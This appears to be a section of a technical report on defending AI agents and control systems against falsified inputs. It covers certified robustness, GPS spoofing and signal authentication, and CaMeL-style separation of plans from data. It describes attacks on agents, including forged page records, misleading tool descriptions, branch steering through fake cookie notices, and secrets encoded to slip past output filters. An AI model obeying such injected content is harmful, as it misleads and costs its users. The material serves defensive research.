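If the safety policy consists of suitable written rules, the check is exact and takes less than a microsecond. In a test with French rules on income limits for social housing, a program that looked only at the reported values granted all 1,773 cases in which two errors were harmless separately but harmful together, while CAGE granted none. If there are no written rules, CAGE trains a model on past decisions and certifies the model, so the guarantee also depends on how well the model has learned the policy. In one test on card transactions, 8.2% of the actions that a learned version certified were unsafe for some record within the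 budget.

The exact version let the agent act alone on 57% of ordinary card transactions and 46% of decisions based on telemetry. The learned versions let it act alone on only 2% to 14%, and people would have to review the rest.

Delattre and colleagues set the budget by injecting faults into software, so it describes small accidents better than determined attackers. It excludes invented identities and compromised tools. Errors from old data can also exceed the budget. Once card data were more than about ten seconds old, over 5% of errors were larger than 0.10. As the researchers accepted older data, the share of actions the whole system wrongly allowed rose from 1.8% to 7.1%, even though every certificate remained correct within its budget. A shopping agent could use the same kind of check to stop if a small error might put a price over its user's limit, but the check would not detect a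 price that a seller had understated by $20.

### Certifying a failure rate

An agent can also choose the wrong tool because someone has published a misleading description of one. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, argue that a norm can't define the attacker's budget here, because tool descriptions consist of words and data formats, and no natural distance separates a harmless edit from a misleading one. They replace the budget with a specific random attacker, a language model that writes plausible tool descriptions and adapts them to the agent's previous choice.

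They ran 1,000 trials with four small open models as the agent. Without the attacker, the models chose a suitable tool at least 69% to 75% of the time. Over ten rounds against the attacker's most effective descriptions, their success rate was at most about 20%. Both bounds hold with 95% confidence. The comparison exaggerates the damage, because an agent failed the ten-round test if it chose wrongly once. An agent with a 75% chance of choosing correctly in each of ten independent rounds would pass only 6% of the time. In a single round, the upper limit on one model's success rate still fell from 81% to 50%.

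An upper limit on success can show that an agent is fragile, but not that it is safe. SecAlign, which trains models to resist planted commands, raised the ten-round limit only from 20% to 30%. Putting a suitable tool on the agent's list in every round raised it to 43%. Even a high lower limit would not cover an attacker who writes different descriptions, so Yeon and colleagues restrict their certificates to the attacker they describe.

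### Outside the budget

A certificate covers only observations that differ from the true one by no more than its budget. SHIFT, for example, replaces a street scene with a realistic image of an empty crossing, which differs from the true image by far more than any certified radius. The certificate calculation does not reveal the replacement, because a smoothed classifier can be just as confident about the false image and compute just as large a radius around it.

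Certificates based on random samples can also be wrong even when the corruption stays within their budget. If each one holds with 99.9% confidence and the errors are independent, an agent that relies on 1,000 of them has up to a 63% chance that at least one is wrong. Keeping that chance below 1% would require 99.999% confidence in each certificate, which takes more samples or leaves a smaller certified radius.

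## Authenticating sources and keeping data apart from commands

Certificates offer little protection against a seller's false price or a forged satellite signal. A defender can instead check who produced an observation, or restrict what the agent can do in response to it. Neither approach requires judging whether the observation looks true.

### Signed satellite data

The civil GPS signals that the Texas researchers imitated carry no signature. Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their navigation data through a free service called OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication), which became operational on 24 July 2025. The European Space Agency (*Galileo vs. spoofing*, 2026) puts the service's coverage at close to 100% of the world and expects many receivers to need only new software to use it.

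Each Galileo satellite broadcasts data about its orbit and clock, together with a short tag computed from the data with a secret key. About half a minute later, it broadcasts the key. The receiver uses a public key it already holds to check that the broadcast key belongs to Galileo, and then checks that the tag matches the data. A forger who invents an orbit cannot compute the right tag before the key is broadcast. After that, anyone can make valid tags, so the receiver needs a roughly correct clock to reject tags that arrive too late.

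In field tests in Norway, receivers with OSNMA distinguished genuine navigation messages from altered ones. New trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph (a device that records driving times) with OSNMA since December 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). OSNMA lets a receiver recognise data that Galileo did not sign. The centre acknowledges that the service does not prevent spoofing, and the receiver's designer still has to decide how the receiver responds. OSNMA covers only Galileo, although the centre plans to add authentication for GPS data.

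### A genuine signal at the wrong time

OSNMA authenticates the data in the signal, but a receiver calculates its distance to each satellite from the signal's arrival time. Suppose someone picks up the signals at one place and rebroadcasts them at another. Every orbit, clock value and tag is genuine, but a receiver that locks onto the rebroadcast will compute the position of the antenna that picked up the signals. The extra delay is the same for every satellite, so the receiver treats it as an error in its own clock.

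An independent clock accurate to a microsecond would expose any extra path longer than about 300 metres, but most receivers have cheap clocks and set them by the satellites. *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide*, from the EU's space programme agency (EUSPA), notes that OSNMA makes the signal less predictable and so harder to replicate. This hinders attackers who generate signals in advance much more than those who relay real ones.

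A second service will authenticate the part of the signal that receivers use to measure distance. It encrypts a code pattern in one of Galileo's signals, so a forger cannot generate the pattern in advance. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, internal testing began in December 2025, and the plan was to encrypt the pattern on the whole constellation by the end of 2026. A delayed copy of the entire signal would still contain the right pattern, so receivers will also need to check the signal's timing.

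### Signed readings from a fooled sensor

Engineers can use the same idea inside a machine. A sensor numbers each reading and attaches a tag computed with a key it shares with the controller. The controller rejects a reading if the tag does not match or the number is old. The numbers are essential against recordings like those Stuxnet replayed, because the tag on an old reading is still valid.

Where the check happens also matters. Stuxnet had infected the controllers, which could have accepted genuine readings and still sent recorded ones to the operators. The operators' display would have to check the sensors' own tags to detect the substitution.

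A valid tag proves which sensor reported a value, but not that the value is right. An accelerometer shaken by sound waves would still attach valid tags to its false readings. Pulse fingerprinting goes further by checking the light that reaches a lidar, but the roadside laser could still hide a pedestrian from a lidar that used fingerprinting.

### Identifiers an attacker cannot predict

A forged record deceives a language model only if the model mistakes it for a tool's own output. Choi and colleagues deceived browser agents that numbered the elements of each page in order, so someone writing a review could predict the number of the "buy" button. In their July 2026 tests, the researchers replaced these numbers with random six-character codes.

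With sequential numbers, six models accepted the forged element in 33% to 100% of cases. With random codes, the rate was 0% for every model, and accuracy on ordinary tasks did not change. When the researchers gave the attacker the correct code, the rate rose to between 60% and 100%, so the defense works only while the code stays secret. If the codes use lower-case letters and digits, there are about 2.2 billion possibilities, and a blind guess would almost certainly fail.

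Adding random codes to the field names in other records helped less. In AgentDojo, it lowered the success rate of forged-data attacks from 49.1% to 28.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 86.5% to 83.3%. The attacks that still worked added a whole item, such as an invented transaction, to a list. The agent included the item in the total even though it lacked the right code.

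The researchers also tried deleting every character that could be mistaken for part of a record's structure. This blocked most forgeries, but accuracy on ordinary web tasks fell from at least 98% to between 67% and 81%, because links and file paths contain the same characters.

Even if a random code shows that a price is in the shop's real price field, the seller may have entered a false price.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

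CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps outside content away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent between two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program. It never sees the content that the tools return.
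2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs a fact from a page or an email, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which cannot call tools. This model returns a value in a set format, such as a number or an email address.
4. The interpreter stores each value with a record of where it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their records.
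5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a rule, written in advance, to the values and their records. It then allows or refuses the call.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in an email and send him a reminder. A command in that email cannot add a step to the plan, but it could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design had this weakness. CaMeL records that the address came from the email, so a rule can block the message or require the user's approval before it is sent.

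In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) estimated how much each part contributes by sorting AgentDojo's 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97, the attack needed an action that the plan for the user's task would never contain, so fixing the plan was generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the attack could work within the plan, so stopping it depended on the rules.

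One odd exception occurred when the task was to read a file and follow its instructions. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, and two attacks succeeded this way with the rules switched off.

### The cost in completed tasks

Several groups have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL with its rules blocked every attack and completed 37.5% of the banking tasks, about half as many as without the rules.

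*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it with 15 open models, most of them small. Some often wrote programs that would not run, and one model did so in 68% of episodes, so weak programming accounts for part of the loss. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 harder tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life.

| Test of CaMeL | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Completed without a defense |
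|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, forged data, strict setting | 0% | 36.5% | 86.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, average of 15 models | 0.14% | 24.9% | 59.4% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4o on AgentDyn | 0% | 0% | 53.3% |

CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn because they all require the agent to change its plan after seeing something new, such as a checkout page that requires a login. Li and colleagues count only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. Real errands probably fall between the two benchmarks, but shopping on unfamiliar websites is likely closer to AgentDyn.

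The protection also depends on tracking each value's origin correctly. In CaMeL's normal setting, 23.1% of Choi and colleagues' forgeries succeeded. The software had a bug that dropped the record of a value's origin when the quarantined model extracted that value. The strict setting, which also tracks how untrusted values influence the program's decisions, blocked all the forgeries.

Garby and colleagues found a subtler gap in the tracking. If a program changes a variable only when an account balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when it changes, so an unchanged variable can leave the system. The researchers designed a programming language that closes such gaps, with proofs checked by computer. Their agent resisted the attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs and completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with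 its rules. It achieved this partly by letting the plan mark some outside data as trustworthy.

### Successors in 2026

CaMeL applies its rules as the plan runs, so it may detect a forbidden step only after most of the work is done. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before it starts. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, their software checks every path through the plan for a disconnection without approval. If it finds one, it sends that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents. Like the original, it needs descriptions of what each tool returns, because the privileged model writes the plan before any tool returns results.

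*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) proposes a lighter form of separation. Before calling a tool, the agent states which values it needs and in what format. A language model then extracts only those values from the result. When a task needs a whole text, such as an email to summarize, a second step removes passages that trigger tool calls. With both steps, existing attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average, but the researchers did not test attacks designed against the method.

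Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to plan for. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the privileged model write a plan with a branch for every situation it can foresee. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defense, the defended agent completed 28% on a single attempt and 57% when success on any of five attempts counted.

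### A false price in a fixed plan

Suppose a user asks the shopping agent for running shoes under $80 with a rating of at least 4.5. The privileged model plans to search a shop, read the price and rating of each result, discard any that fail either test, and send the cheapest remaining pair to the user's home. One pair actually costs $99 and has a rating of 4.6. The table shows what that pair's seller can achieve by changing the product page.

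| Change to the page | What the plan receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A command to buy a gift card | Price 99, rating 4.6 | The plan has no such step, and the agent rejects the shoes |
| A different delivery address | Price 99, rating 4.6 | The plan uses the user's own address, and the agent rejects the shoes |
| A false price of $79 | Price 79, rating 4.6 | The agent buys the shoes if no cheaper pair qualifies |

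The table assumes the quarantined model ignores the command. If the command made the model return a price of 79, the result would be the same as with the false price.

CaMeL correctly records that the price came from the seller's page, but no simple rule can use this record to block the false price without also stopping the agent from buying anything else it finds, because those purchases depend on a seller's page too.

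Both attacks that succeeded against Garby and colleagues' agent were of this kind. The user had told the agent to read a file and pay as the file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as a limit of any defense based on where data comes from, and CaMeL's designers also place them outside its scope.

False addresses are easier to handle than false prices because a rule can restrict where the agent sends things. If the user asks for the shoes to go to the address in a relative's email, the software can ask the user to confirm that address. A false diagnosis is harder to handle because a rule about destinations won't block it. An agent that summarizes a patient's records for a doctor will pass on a forged diagnosis, and the doctor is the intended recipient.

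False data on a screen can also determine which planned branch an agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Most of their plans include a step for closing cookie notices. A fake notice inside an advertisement led the agent to click through to the attacker's website, which the plan permitted. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and having a second model check each click, but neither reliably stopped their attacks.

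### Limiting what an action can do

CapLite, a system by Xu and colleagues, restricts the values an agent may act on. The user's request must state every recipient, amount, item identifier and web destination exactly, or the software asks the user. The agent also fixes its list of actions before reading any outside content. None of the 13,935 attacks in the main test succeeded. CapLite completed 28.1% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than CaMeL, with less than a fifth of the computation.

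False data can still affect the text of messages, dates and the agent's final answer. In the shoe example, the user has not named a specific pair, so CapLite would have to ask before buying. The false price would then cause harm only if the user also believed it.

Rahman and Kim tested limits on where an agent can send data. When the agent could contact only addresses on an approved list, no attack leaked the secret, however the attacker worded the page. But the list also stops the agent from sending anything to legitimate addresses that are not on it. Using one model to read the page and another to hold the secret also reduced leaks to zero, and the agent still completed 90% of ordinary tasks. A filter that searched outgoing messages for the secret was less reliable, because the model could encode it in a form the filter missed.

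For purchases, the useful limit is on the amount charged. If the user's bank refuses any charge above $80, a shop that advertises $79 and charges $99 gets nothing, because the bank checks the actual charge and not the advertised price. The limit doesn't reveal whether the shoes are fake, but it caps the loss at $80. The user can reduce that loss further by letting the agent choose only sellers that accept returns. Irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, need a stricter rule or a person's approval. CAGE, for example, refers a payment to a person if a small error in the data could make the payment unsafe.

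### When the user has to confirm

A confirmation prompt protects the user only if it contains information the attacker could not falsify. Claude in Chrome's prompt did not show which button Claude was about to click, so it gave no protection against Choi and colleagues' forgery. Software could have looked up the real button in its own table and displayed that button's label, "buy".

Asking a model to explain the risk may not help a person spot forged data. Choi and colleagues tested a checking model that could refer suspicious actions to a person. It let 94 of 108 forged-data attacks through and referred the other 14. It identified the forged data as the problem in only one of those 14, so a person reading the other 13 explanations would have investigated the wrong problem.

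Willison warns that people who must constantly approve actions may start saying yes to everything. He mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. If a shopping agent asks for approval of every page it opens, the user will probably check less carefully when it asks to make a payment. A single prompt just before the purchase, showing the seller's name and the amount the card will be charged, gives the user more information for the decision.

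### Safe fallback for machines

A person cannot approve a drone controller's actions hundreds of times a second, but engineers can limit those actions. The most dependable limits do not use the suspect sensor. A mechanical relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high, even if the electronic gauge shows a normal value. A limit on how sharply an autopilot may turn protects against sudden false readings but not against a slow drift, like the one that led the crew of the spoofed yacht off course through gentle corrections.

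A controller can also switch to a simpler mode when its inputs become doubtful. The ArduPilot autopilot can make a drone land or hold its height if its position estimate becomes unreliable. Neither mode needs a horizontal position, so a false one can no longer steer the drone, although it can still drift in the wind. Designers have to make sure that the fallback does not depend on the suspect sensor, even indirectly. The White Sands drone's height estimate, for example, depended partly on GPS.

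In the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, a simple, well-tested controller takes over when a more complex one brings the machine too close to an unsafe state. The switch relies on an estimate of the machine's state. If an attacker has falsified that estimate, the simple controller may take over too late or not at all, unless the switch has its own sensor.

A fallback also has to lead to a safe state. A ship with suspect GPS can navigate by dead reckoning for a while, but the error grows, as it did on the *Royal Majesty*. A factory robot can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash.
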